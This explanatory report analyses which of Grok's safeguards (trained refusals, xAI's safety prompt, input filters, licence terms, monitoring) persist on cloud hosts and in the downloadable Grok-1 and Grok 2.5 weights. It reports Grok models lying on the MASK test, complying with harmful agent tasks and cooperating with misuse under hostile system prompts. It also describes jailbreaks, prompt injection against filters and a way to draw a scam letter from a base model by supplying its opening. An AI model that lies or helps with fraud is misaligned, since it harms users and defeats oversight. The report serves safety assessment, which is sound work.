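# Grok outside xAI's servers: which safeguards travel with open weights and cloud-hosted models

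## Where a model's safeguards can sit

Grok is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. It is also the name of the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk founded xAI, the company behind both. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and on 6 July the business adopted the trading name SpaceXAI (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). The legal entity is still XAI LLC, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which describes a model the company released in August, uses the two names interchangeably.

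Like other developers, xAI tries to keep its models from helping with crime and other severe harm. Some of its safeguards are part of the model. Others run beside it on xAI's servers, so a copy of Grok on somebody else's machine does not automatically have them.

### From a file of numbers to a chatbot

A language model's weights are a file of numbers, set during training, that determine what text the model produces for a given input. Grok-1, whose weights xAI published in March 2024, has 314 billion of them, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1*. Anyone with the file and large enough hardware can run the model without the developer. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights. This is a weaker condition than being open source. Most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in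 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Training has two broad stages. The first and most expensive, pre-training, produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add four more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes as refining the model with sample prompts and ready-made answers. If some of these samples pair harmful requests with polite refusals, the model learns to refuse. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Grok-1 is a base model, while the Grok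 2.5 weights that xAI published in August 2025 have been through post-training.

The party running the model usually puts its own text, the system prompt, before the user's message, and the user rarely sees it. The system prompt might set a tone, give today's date or list subjects to avoid. The part with instructions on what to refuse is called the safety prompt. This text influences the answer in the same way as any other input, but it is not in the weights, so it has no effect on a conversation that doesn't include it.

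A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests or answers. An input filter can block a request before it reaches Grok. Cloud companies' content filters can also check Grok's answers.

Several businesses may stand between the user and the weights. The host is the company whose computers run the model. An operator builds a product on the model, such as a letter-writing assistant, and may not own computers able to run the model. A gateway passes calls to a model that another company runs, so the operator does not need a separate account with every developer.

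Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat window and filters. The Grok app is a system, but someone who downloads Grok gets only a model.

### Six places, and who controls each

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, sort technical safeguards by the stage of a model's life at which they apply, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Safeguards can sit in six places, and place matters more than stage for whether they survive a move to other computers, because a safeguard's place largely determines who controls it.

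The earliest place for a safeguard is the training data. A developer can leave out material such as virology papers, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of data that could make a model more useful for dangerous biology. Only the developer controls this, and only until training ends. SpaceXAI says it trained Grok 4.6 on public data, data it generated itself and data to which it holds rights. The only screening step it describes removed "problematic traces" from examples that Grok 4.5 had written for post-training, and this may have been as much for quality as for safety.

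Trained refusals are the next safeguard, and post-training puts them into the weights. SpaceXAI writes that it trains Grok 4.6 to refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes. The developer decides what the model learns to refuse, but anyone who obtains the weights can train the model further and change what it refuses. Cloud customers do not have the same control, because they send requests to the model without receiving the weights.

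Whoever assembles the model's input controls the system prompt. On xAI's own servers, xAI does this and includes a safety prompt. A host or an operator can also write a system prompt, and the input can contain both, with the host's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's message. In *Microsoft Foundry*, its guide to using Grok on Microsoft's cloud, xAI advises customers to write system prompts that set safety boundaries, which implies that customers have some control over that text.

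Filters run on the computers that a request passes through, so the operator, the gateway and the host can each have one. xAI has its own filters on what SpaceXAI calls "some deployment surfaces", so xAI's own channels need not all have the same ones. Somebody who runs the weights at home can choose not to install a filter or can switch off one that came with the download, which Casper and colleagues call trivial.

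A licence or a set of terms is also a safeguard, but it applies to people and has no effect on text. xAI's Acceptable Use Policy covers those who use its service, and a cloud company has its own contract with its customers. The licence for the Grok 2.5 weights (xAI, 2025) makes the person who downloads them responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". Whoever wrote the terms controls them and can enforce them against anyone they can identify.

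The last safeguard is monitoring, together with the power to act on misuse. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, and repair or withdraw a model that proves dangerous, as Casper and colleagues describe. To stop misuse, a company must be able to both see the traffic and control the model. That control lies with the party whose servers handle the requests, which is the user when someone runs downloaded weights.

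### Four routes from Grok to a user

Grok reaches people in four ways, which differ above all in whose computers do the work.

| Route | Examples | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's own apps and API | Grok on the web, on phones and in X; the API for developers | xAI |
| A cloud that runs the model itself | Microsoft Foundry | The cloud company |
| A gateway or product that forwards calls | OpenRouter, Vercel | xAI |
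| Downloaded weights | Grok-1, Grok 2.5 | Whoever downloaded the file |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program call another, and developers use it to put Grok inside their own products. The brand a user sees on the screen doesn't reliably show which company's servers handle a request. For example, SpaceXAI offers a Grok add-in that runs inside Microsoft Word. Because the add-in is xAI's product, its requests presumably go to xAI and not to Microsoft's copy of the model.

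Suppose a man wants to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. He asks Grok for a letter in the style of her bank's fraud department, telling her to move her money to a "safe" account, and he says what the letter is for. Safeguards in the training data offer no obvious way to stop him, however he reaches Grok, because writing a forged bank letter takes the same skill as writing a real one. Which other safeguards apply depends on whether he uses xAI's servers, a cloud provider or a copy of the open weights.

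In the Grok app, his message goes to xAI's servers, where an input filter may check it first. SpaceXAI lists child sexual abuse material, self-harm, biological and chemical weapons, and cyber misuse as the dangers its filters address. Fraud is not on the list, so the message would probably pass. The servers then place xAI's safety prompt before the message, and the model either writes the letter or refuses, depending on that prompt and the model's post-training. If it writes the letter, xAI can still detect the misuse later and close his account. xAI controls all of these safeguards. If he used a product built on xAI's API instead, the product's operator could also try to stop him with its own prompt or filter. But he could open an API account himself, which would make him both operator and user, and he would be unlikely to write instructions against his own scheme.

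On Microsoft Foundry, the message goes to an endpoint (an address that accepts calls to the model) that Microsoft manages, and xAI's servers play no part in producing the answer. xAI contributes only the post-training it did before the model arrived there. Microsoft can block the request or the reply with its content filter, which according to xAI is "often enabled by default", and in some cases it adds its own safety prompt. It can also close the customer's account. The operator can intervene in the same ways as before, but that doesn't help if the operator is the swindler. xAI could perhaps press Microsoft to act under their partnership, but it would first have to hear about the letter.

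A gateway adds parties but doesn't change where the model runs. Say the man uses a letter-writing website that sends its calls through OpenRouter to xAI. Both the website and OpenRouter can refuse his request. If neither does, it reaches xAI's servers, where xAI's safety prompt and any filter that covers the API apply. But xAI may not be able to identify him, because the call can arrive under the gateway's or the website's account. In that case, only the gateway and the website can identify and block him.

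If the man downloads the weights, none of his messages has to leave his own machines. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, lists Grok 2.5 at about 500 gigabytes and specifies eight graphics processors. Whether he buys or rents the hardware, he is host, operator and user in one, so nobody else places a prompt before his message, filters it or keeps a record of it. If he runs Grok 2.5, the only thing in his way is whatever tendency to refuse xAI's post-training left in the weights. Grok-1 lacks even that because, as the Canadian research body Vector Institute explains in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, its weights had no fine-tuning or alignment training. The Grok 2.5 licence forbids unlawful use, so xAI would have a claim against him if it found out that he had used the model unlawfully. If a company downloads the weights and offers the model to the public, that company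 is the host and can stop the man at the same points as Microsoft can.

### What "travels with the model" means

A safeguard travels with the model if it still acts at a new location when nobody there does anything to restore it.

By this definition, a safeguard has travelled if it still has an effect when someone copies the weights to a fresh machine, starts the model with an empty system prompt and no additional software, and sends it the swindler's request. Ordinary setup does not count as restoring a safeguard. For example, xAI tells people who download Grok 2.5 to format their messages with the correct chat template, which is the layout of speakers and turns that the model learned in post-training.

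A safeguard that travels can still be weak or removable. For example, a model may arrive with a tendency to refuse that fails as soon as a user rewords the request. Casper and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the safeguards they study to apply to open-weight releases and also resist trivial removal. Under the definition above, a trained refusal travels even if the new holder of the weights can later train it away. Someone has to act to remove it, whereas a system prompt is missing from the start unless someone adds one.

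A host or an operator can rebuild safeguards that do not travel with the model. OpenAI writes of its open-weight gpt-oss models that some developers will have to add safeguards "in order to replicate the system-level protections" of its own service. Microsoft's content filter on Grok is a rebuilt safeguard, and so is a safety prompt that an operator copies word for word from xAI. A rebuilt safeguard may be stricter than the original, but it exists because a particular host or operator chose to add it. The next host, or another customer of the same host, may not make the same choice.

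Whether a safeguard travels with Grok matters only when a cloud provider runs the model itself or someone downloads the weights. On the gateway route, the model stays on xAI's servers. The licence's duties still apply when the weights are copied to a new machine, without anyone there having to restore them. But the licence doesn't block requests, so it prevents misuse only if someone obeys or enforces it.

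## The safety prompt and input filters on xAI's own servers

Grok runs without xAI's safety prompt and input filters when it is hosted on somebody else's computers. It loses more protection if more of its refusals came from them, but xAI has published only part of the information needed to work out how many did.

### What the safety prompt contains

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that xAI puts the safety prompt before every conversation on its own servers. (A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model, its safeguards and its test results. Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper, faster variant of Grok 4.) An operator can add restrictions in a system message, such as a ban on adult content, but the safety prompt still comes first.

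The prompt tells Grok not to answer requests that show clear intent to take part in any of twelve activities. Three of them concern the sexual exploitation of children. The rest include violent crime and terrorism, hacking, social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or secrets), making weapons or illegal drugs, and attacks on infrastructure. xAI limits the ban to clear intent because a model has too little information about a user's situation to tell malice from curiosity. The policy mentions fraud by name, so it covers the man who asks for a forged bank letter and says what it is for. It would not obviously apply if he asked for a specimen of such a letter without saying why.

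The prompt also ranks instructions in case they conflict. *Grok API*, a page hosted outside xAI's own site, reproduces the wording, which says that the core policies "take highest precedence" and that the operator's messages outrank the user's. This works only if the model has learned to respect such a ranking, and xAI (2025) writes in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that it trains its models to do so. A company that runs the model on its own servers gets this learned behavior with the weights but not xAI's core policies, so it decides what goes at the top of the ranking.

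For xAI, an advantage of a prompt is that it can change the text without retraining the model, which also makes emergency edits possible.

### What the filters catch

For Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, xAI's filters reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The biology and chemistry filters narrowly target the steps at which somebody building such a weapon would most need help, including planning, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining a pathogen and growing it. xAI identified these steps with experts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute RAND and others. When a filter detects one of these topics in a conversation, it returns a brief refusal.

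xAI had a reason to add these filters to a model that already had instructions to refuse. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 answered 60% of questions correctly through the API, while human experts averaged 22.1%, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). xAI ran that test with the safeguards removed. The knowledge is therefore in the weights and goes wherever they go, while the filter that guards it stays on the server.

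xAI had no dedicated filters for other dangers in 2025. It judged the refusal policy sufficient for hacking because Grok 4 was still much weaker than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied mainly on the secrecy of the information and the difficulty of getting materials, with the system prompt as an extra layer. In these areas, a host that drops xAI's prompt removes the only safeguard xAI had added outside the weights.

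xAI first published error rates for a filter in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which came out that November with what the company described as a new and more robust filter model. The measure is the false negative rate, the share of forbidden requests that the filter lets through.

| Requests for restricted knowledge | Plain request | With prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.03 | 0.20 |
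| Chemistry | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Prompt injection, here meaning text added to a request to manipulate the filter, raised the filter's miss rate in biology from 3 in 100 to 20 in 100. The share of requests that ended in a harmful answer was probably lower, since Grok might refuse some that the filter missed, but xAI doesn't report that share. Multiplying the filter's miss rate by Grok's answer rate could greatly underestimate it, because a trick that works on one language model may well work on another.

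xAI accepts a system for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. On plain requests the Grok 4.1 filter met that threshold without any help from Grok. Under injection it would not have, and the framework doesn't mention whether the threshold applies to attacks.

The filters may also cover less of xAI's own service than they once did. In August 2025, xAI wrote that it had deployed the biology and chemistry filters "across all product surfaces". By July 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) stated only that the model "may be augmented" with filters. A month later, SpaceXAI limited them to "some deployment surfaces" for Grok 4.6, without naming any. The wording may just be looser, or it may have changed because the newer models launched as coding tools and through gateways before they reached the consumer apps. A customer of xAI's API can no longer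 infer from the model card that filters are in place.

### What xAI measured, and the figure it left out

xAI's main measure of refusals is the answer rate, the share of requests that the model should refuse but answers. For Grok 4, xAI wrote queries that showed clear intent to commit crimes and translated them into five other languages, which gave a set of several thousand. A second model judged whether Grok had refused each one. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a refusal, first in the user's message and then in the operator's system message.

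Through the API, Grok 4 had an answer rate of 0.00 on the plain requests, 0.00 with a jailbreak in the user's message and 0.01 with one in the system message. Since xAI rounds to two decimals, 0.00 means fewer than 5 answers per 1,000 requests. These results cover only English requests, because a settings error, which xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card, had left the other languages out of all earlier results. Every request stated a criminal purpose, so the test doesn't measure how Grok 4 responds to users who hide theirs.

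The 0.01 figure for system-message jailbreaks can't be applied to another host, because the hostile system message in that test came after xAI's safety prompt, which was written to take precedence over it. On a server without that prompt, the same message would have had no competing instruction above it.

Grok did worse when it had tools. AgentHarm is a public benchmark that gives a model malicious multi-step tasks, such as committing fraud, and measures how often it complies. With the safety prompt in place and no jailbreak, Grok 4 complied at a rate of 0.14, or about one task in seven. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile instructions can divert a model from its assigned task, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.02.

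xAI also measured honesty, with a set of 1,000 questions called MASK. The test asks for the same fact twice, once in a situation that rewards a lie and once neutrally, and counts a lie if the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. To take an invented example, a system prompt might cast the model as a seller of bottled water, whose customer asks whether the tap water in Paris is poisonous. If it answers yes to the customer and no to a neutral questioner, it has lied. Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 0.43.

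All these results describe Grok 4 with its system prompt. xAI writes that including the refusal policy in the prompt enables the model to refuse "far more harmful requests", that a warning against jailbreaks greatly reduces their success, and that the prompt lowers the model's willingness to carry out harmful agent tasks. But xAI doesn't report the figures without the prompt, which anyone thinking of running Grok that way would need. Its table would look the same whether the prompt had cut the answer rate from 0.60 to 0.00 or from 0.05 to 0.00.

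xAI publishes both sides of such a comparison only for honesty. Grok 4 Fast can answer directly or reason first, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. xAI added a short instruction to the system prompt telling the model to answer factual questions truthfully and, if asked to present something false, to remind the user of the truth.

| Grok 4 Fast, dishonesty rate on MASK | Without the instruction | With it |
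|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| No reasoning | 0.63 | 0.54 |

One short instruction cut the rate of lying by more than half when the model reasoned, but by only a seventh when it did not. This fits xAI's explanation that prompts work on these models because they reason explicitly over the policy before answering. It also suggests that a prompt's effect depends on whether the host runs the model with reasoning. xAI's framework accepts a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, so Grok 4 Fast without reasoning would have missed that standard even with the instruction.

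The safety prompt that xAI deployed with Grok 4 Fast did not include the instruction. One passage of the card implies that it did, but another states that it did not, and the figures are consistent with the second. xAI recommended that developers add the instruction themselves, so even customers on xAI's own servers got the more honest model only if they added it.

This effect shows that a few sentences of prompt could change a Grok model's behaviour a great deal in September 2025. But it is an effect on honesty, so its size can't be used as an estimate of the missing effect on refusal.

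### Tests from outside xAI

Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, six weeks before its model card. Nolan (2025) covered the omission in the Fortune article *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Several outsiders tested the model before the card came out, including one company that varied the system prompt.

The company was SplxAI, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems, including one that rewrites system prompts to make them harder to attack. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025) tested Grok 4 with more than 1,000 attack scenarios in three conditions. In the first, the model received only user messages. In the second, it also had a basic system prompt for a finance chatbot, with concise safety rules like those an average software company might write. In the third, SplxAI's tool had hardened that prompt. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

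| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, none | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

If these numbers are roughly right, a system prompt accounted for nearly all of Grok 4's resistance to SplxAI's attacks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then more than a year old, had a little resistance even without one.

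SplxAI had a commercial interest in this result, since it was selling the remedy, and its page invites readers to contact its sales team. Some of the scores also mean less than they seem to. Both models score zero on business alignment without a prompt because they had no business brief to follow. The perfect safety score in the last row comes from a tool that rewrites the prompt and retests it until the model resists the original attacks, so it shows how well the prompt fits those attacks and may not hold for new ones. The jump from 0.42 to 98.81 is more convincing because the basic prompt had no such tuning. That result also did the least for SplxAI's sales, since any customer could write such a prompt unaided. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* repeats SplxAI's figures but adds no test of its own.

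The meaning of "no system prompt" in SplxAI's test is also unclear. Grok 4's weights were not public, so SplxAI must have reached the model through a service. If that service was xAI's API and xAI was already adding its safety prompt there, the 0.42 would mean that the prompt failed almost completely. The prompt was probably absent or much weaker at the time. xAI described it only in August, as implemented "as of this writing", and an answer rate of 0.00 would otherwise be hard to reconcile with SplxAI's result. If so, the July test came close to measuring Grok 4's behaviour without a safety prompt, which xAI's card left out.

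Holistic AI, another vendor, sent Grok 4 sets of 100 prompts through xAI's official API and scored the replies by hand. It rated 85% to 89% of the replies to direct test prompts as safe, but only 10% of the replies to jailbreaks. In the forum post *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a user reported that the model complied without any jailbreak beyond weak phrases such as "for educational purposes". Their results for direct requests differ, perhaps because they asked for different things. SplxAI and Holistic AI both found that the model gave way when attacked. At launch, Grok 4 probably had some trained refusals that stopped many direct requests but were too weak to stop an adversary.

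None of these tests covers the model as xAI served it from late August onwards, with the safety prompt and filters described in the card.

### From the prompt towards training

xAI never relied on the prompt alone. Grok 4 Fast's post-training included demonstrations of correct refusals, and the fixed prompt, in xAI's description, "reminds" the model of the policy. In its framework of December 2025, xAI goes further and writes that its models naturally tend to refuse malicious requests "even without any safety-specific training data". It gives no figure for this, and SplxAI's result for Grok 4 counts against relying on it.

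Starting with Grok 4.1, xAI appears to rely more on training and less on the system prompt for refusals. It describes its approach to refusals under the heading of safety training, with filters as an additional mitigation, and no longer credits the system prompt with the refusals. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company first fine-tuned that model on examples in which it reasons about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests to help it distinguish between them more precisely. xAI likens the first step to deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI researchers that teaches a model to recall and apply a safety policy without having it in the prompt. If xAI's version works the same way, much of what the safety prompt used to supply is now in the weights.

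The results up to April 2026 are as follows.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak in user's message | Jailbreak in system message | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
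| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

xAI corrected the language error for Grok 4.1, so its score of 0.05 to 0.07 on plain requests covers all six languages, while its predecessors' zeros cover only one. The figures therefore can't show whether the move towards training weakened refusals. Jailbreaks did not make Grok 4.1 safer, though the table might suggest it. For that model, xAI measured whether a jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the model "previously would have refused", which seems to leave out the requests it answered anyway.

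The comparison between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 is fairer because both were tested on the multilingual set. The answer rate fell to 0.00 with Grok 4.20. The better refusals in chat evidently didn't carry over to agent tasks, where the newer model did much worse. Its AgentHarm rate was 0.30, and attackers diverted it in 0.33 of AgentDojo trials, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for Grok 4.1.

Grok 4.20 was also more likely than Grok 4 or Grok 4.1 to cooperate with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it. xAI tested this with an automated audit in which one model builds scenarios that press Grok to cooperate with misuse. When the scenario included such a system prompt, Grok 4.20 cooperated at a rate of 0.32, compared with 0.16 for Grok 4 and 0.20 for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes this to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. That ability applies to harmful prompts as well as safety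 prompts, and whoever runs the server chooses which kind to use.

xAI changed its tests again for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, whose cards date from July and August 2026. The harmful queries now range from overt to well hidden, which makes them harder and more realistic than the earlier set. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 1.10% of them and Grok 4.6 with 0.93%. Compliance fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on the company's standard collection of jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a separate jailbreak benchmark.

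xAI's description of the system prompt's job has changed too. In 2025 its main job was to make Grok refuse. According to the cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, training teaches refusal, while system prompts steer the model towards honesty and keep it from refusing harmless requests. The prompts still give special attention to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a host left out this prompt, Grok 4.6 might therefore refuse too much in some areas and too little in others, though xAI has published no test of either effect.

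The results for honesty are less consistent. xAI reports that training Grok 4.1 to be honest made it lie less, yet its rate of lying on the MASK test was 46% to 49%, slightly above the 43% that Grok 4 reached with the help of its prompt. Grok 4.20 scored 27% on a modified version of the test. The later figures, 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, are much lower, but they come from a version that no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. Many MASK scenarios put the model in a role, so the new grading could account for much of the fall.

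xAI has since released Grok 4.7, in September 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that it has a new base model and new safeguards, and that the company claims record scores for blocking malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. With a new base model, results for Grok 4.6 are a weak guide to how it would behave without a prompt.

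### Does Grok refuse less without the prompt?

Grok's refusals depend on the safety prompt, which the server's operator supplies, so Grok will probably refuse less when the operator leaves the prompt out.

The claim about who supplies the prompt is the well-supported one, and it holds for every Grok model. Other hosts can still use a safety prompt. They could copy the safety rules from the system prompts xAI publishes for its consumer products, or write their own, as Microsoft has done for some Grok models.

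Whether refusals depend on the prompt has a different answer for each generation:

- For Grok 4, the evidence is good. xAI says that the prompt made a large difference, which is hardly a boast about the model underneath, and SplxAI found a very large one. The exact size is uncertain, since xAI withheld its figure and SplxAI used its own attacks and its own prompt.
- For Grok 4 Fast, xAI repeats the statement almost word for word. The honesty experiment shows that the model was sensitive to its prompt, but with refusals training may have done more of the work. Without reasoning, the model could not think through the policy, and it still refused practically everything.
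- From Grok 4.1 onwards, the evidence is thin. xAI credits training, and its description of the method makes that plausible. It tested Grok 4.1 with the production system prompt in place, though, and reports the later models' refusals without separating the prompt's share from the rest. The audit of Grok 4.20 shows that a bad system prompt does harm, which is a different matter from showing that an empty one does.

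The argument may apply less to the models that people can download. xAI writes that generations before Grok 4, which include Grok 2.5, showed "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". If Grok 2.5 would help with crimes on xAI's servers, it has fewer refusals to lose when people run it elsewhere.

The conclusion also assumes, without support from either premise, that nothing at the new location makes up for the lost safeguards. SplxAI's basic prompt, an ordinary set of instructions for a finance chatbot, brought Grok 4's safety score close to 99, so a company that deploys Grok with sensible instructions of its own may lose little. The loss mainly affects deployments without such instructions, and the people most likely to leave the prompt empty include those who want harmful answers.

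xAI could measure the effect by running its refusal test twice on the same model, once with its safety prompt and once with an empty system prompt, with the filters off both times. This would take little extra work. The company already removes the safeguards when it tests what its models know about biology and hacking, and SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted configuration of Grok 4.6 to check its results on cyber capabilities.

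## What the downloadable Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 files contain

Anyone who downloads Grok-1 or Grok 2.5 can run it without a safety prompt or a filter, so what the model refuses depends on its training. That training differs greatly between the two releases.

### Grok-1, a copy from before the chatbot training

xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. xAI describes it as the raw checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from a pre-training phase that ended in October 2023, with no fine-tuning for dialogue or anything else. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that also permits commercial use.

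The public Grok chatbot ran on a version that xAI had tuned for conversation but didn't publish. Reports of what the chatbot would or wouldn't say in early 2024 therefore don't show how the downloadable model behaves.

Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its weights to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Each token passes through 64 layers, according to notes by Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputing. Each layer contains eight blocks called experts, and a small component picks two of them for each token, which is why xAI says that 25% of the weights are active on a given token. xAI's *Grok-1 (314B)*, the text file that accompanies the weights, lists 86 billion active parameters (another word for weights), or 27% of the 314 billion total. The difference presumably comes from parts of the model that are outside the experts and process every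 token.

Grok-1 uses only two of its eight experts for each token, which reduces computation but not memory. The whole model has to be loaded because the next token may need a different pair. Willison (2024) estimated in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that this takes about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than any home computer has. A determined person can rent that much, so the memory requirement mostly deters casual users.

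The download is a 318-gigabyte torrent, about one byte per parameter. The *grok-1* repository on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, contains a folder with the weights, short instructions and the text file mentioned above. GitHub, a site for sharing software, hosts xAI's code for running the model. A base model's only possible safeguard is in its training data, but xAI disclosed only that this was a large amount of text, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it removed dangerous material before training.

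### What a base model does with a harmful request

Suppose the swindler from the earlier example runs Grok-1 and instructs it to write a letter from a bank's fraud department. The model may continue the text with the letter, or with another instruction, such as one to write the customer's reply.

He would do better to type the start of the document he wants:

> Dear Mrs Hughes, our fraud team has detected an attempt to withdraw money from your account. To keep your savings safe, please

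Given the start of a letter, Grok-1 may well write the rest. Telling it that the letter is for a fraud would only add more text to continue. A chat model trained to refuse might do so because of that stated purpose, but Grok-1 was not trained to treat a stated purpose as a reason to stop.

A base model can still refuse a request if a refusal is the most likely continuation of the text. When *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base models, Qwen refused 97.5% of them, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%, possibly because their developers had filtered the pre-training data or added safety examples to it. There is little reason to expect Grok-1 to refuse as often. xAI mentions no such examples, and the model's pre-training ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when the web contained far fewer chatbot refusals to imitate. A user who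 met a refusal could also reword the prompt so that a refusal was no longer a likely continuation.

Grok-1 is still awkward to use for crime because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. A scammer with no technical skill would get more usable scam letters from almost any chatbot that would write them. A more skilled user can fine-tune Grok-1 into an assistant and choose whether the training examples include refusals.

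### One chat model with two names

Elon Musk announced the Grok 2.5 release on X on 23 August 2025. Some reports give 24 August because it was already that date in Beijing. Deep News' *Musk Announces Open-Sourcing of Grok AI Model* (2025) gives both dates.

The released model goes by two names, Grok 2 and Grok 2.5. Earlier that month Musk had promised to open Grok 2, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. At release, he called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as xAI's best model of the previous year. The files are in a repository named grok-2, whose page calls the model Grok 2 throughout. The press used both names, sometimes in the same paragraph, as in The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, and Deep News wrote "Grok-2.5 (actually Grok-2)".

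The names Grok 2 and Grok 2.5 refer to the same downloadable weights, but it is unclear which version of Grok 2 these are. xAI updated Grok 2 during 2024 and says only that it trained and used the released model that year, without giving a month or version number. A test of "Grok 2" run through xAI's service in 2024 may therefore have used somewhat different weights from those in the download.

xAI's page doesn't give the number of parameters either. When a Hugging Face user, amgadhasan, in *What do we know about the architecture so far?*, asked about it, one reply gave 314 billion. That was a reasonable mistake. The configuration file names Grok-1's architecture, and the new model has the same arrangement of eight experts with two active. But the two models have layers of different widths. Another user, kimjohn, in *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, worked through the components and arrived at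 269,515,497,472 parameters, of which about 115 billion are active per token.

The dimensions in a copy of the configuration file on Hugging Face confirm the total of 269.5 billion parameters. Most of them, 206 billion, are in the experts. Each of the 64 layers has eight experts, and each expert consists of three grids of 8,192 by 16,384 numbers. Another 52 billion are in blocks that process every token, and the rest are mainly in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and in the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. In kimjohn's breakdown, the figure for the attention layers is about 0.9 billion too low, but the total is correct. Dell, which listed the model for its own servers, also gives 269.5 billion.

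| | Grok-1 | Grok 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 17 March 2024 | 23 August 2025 |
| Stage of training | Base model | Post-trained chat model |
| Parameters | 314 billion | 270 billion |
| Active per token | 86 billion | 115 billion |
| Size of the download | 318 gigabytes | About 500 gigabytes |
| Longest text it can handle | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |

Grok 2.5 has fewer parameters than Grok-1 but is a larger download, because xAI stored each parameter in two bytes instead of one. It can also take in sixteen times as much text at once, enough for a whole book. Whoever runs it therefore has room for a long safety prompt, or for a long text meant to undermine one.

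### What comes with the Grok 2.5 weights

The complete download has 42 files, including the weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and turns each one into a number. xAI's page has instructions for running the model with SGLang, a free program that loads a model and answers requests to it. The command xAI gives shrinks each parameter to one byte as the model loads, so the weights fit on eight graphics processors with a little over 40 gigabytes of memory each.

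xAI's page doesn't spell out the chat template that users have to apply, but links to the place in SGLang's code that contains it. A Hugging Face employee, alvarobartt, in *grok-2-tokenizer*, later packaged the template and a compatible tokenizer as separate files, which makes the model easier to use with other software. His example turns a question about the capital of France into the text that the model receives. That text contains a label for the speaker, the question and a separator. There is no default system prompt, so unless the person running Grok 2.5 writes one, the model gets the user's words and nothing else.

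xAI keeps the system prompts it publishes in another place. Its GitHub account has a repository of prompts for the Grok assistant and for the bot that answers people on X, separate from the repository for Grok-1, as the account's overview page shows (xAI listed both there in October 2025). The safety rules there might work less well on Grok 2.5 than on the models xAI wrote them for, because it dates from before xAI's reasoning models.

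The page mentions no filter. The command listed there starts a server that passes each message to the model and returns the answer, with no other model checking either.

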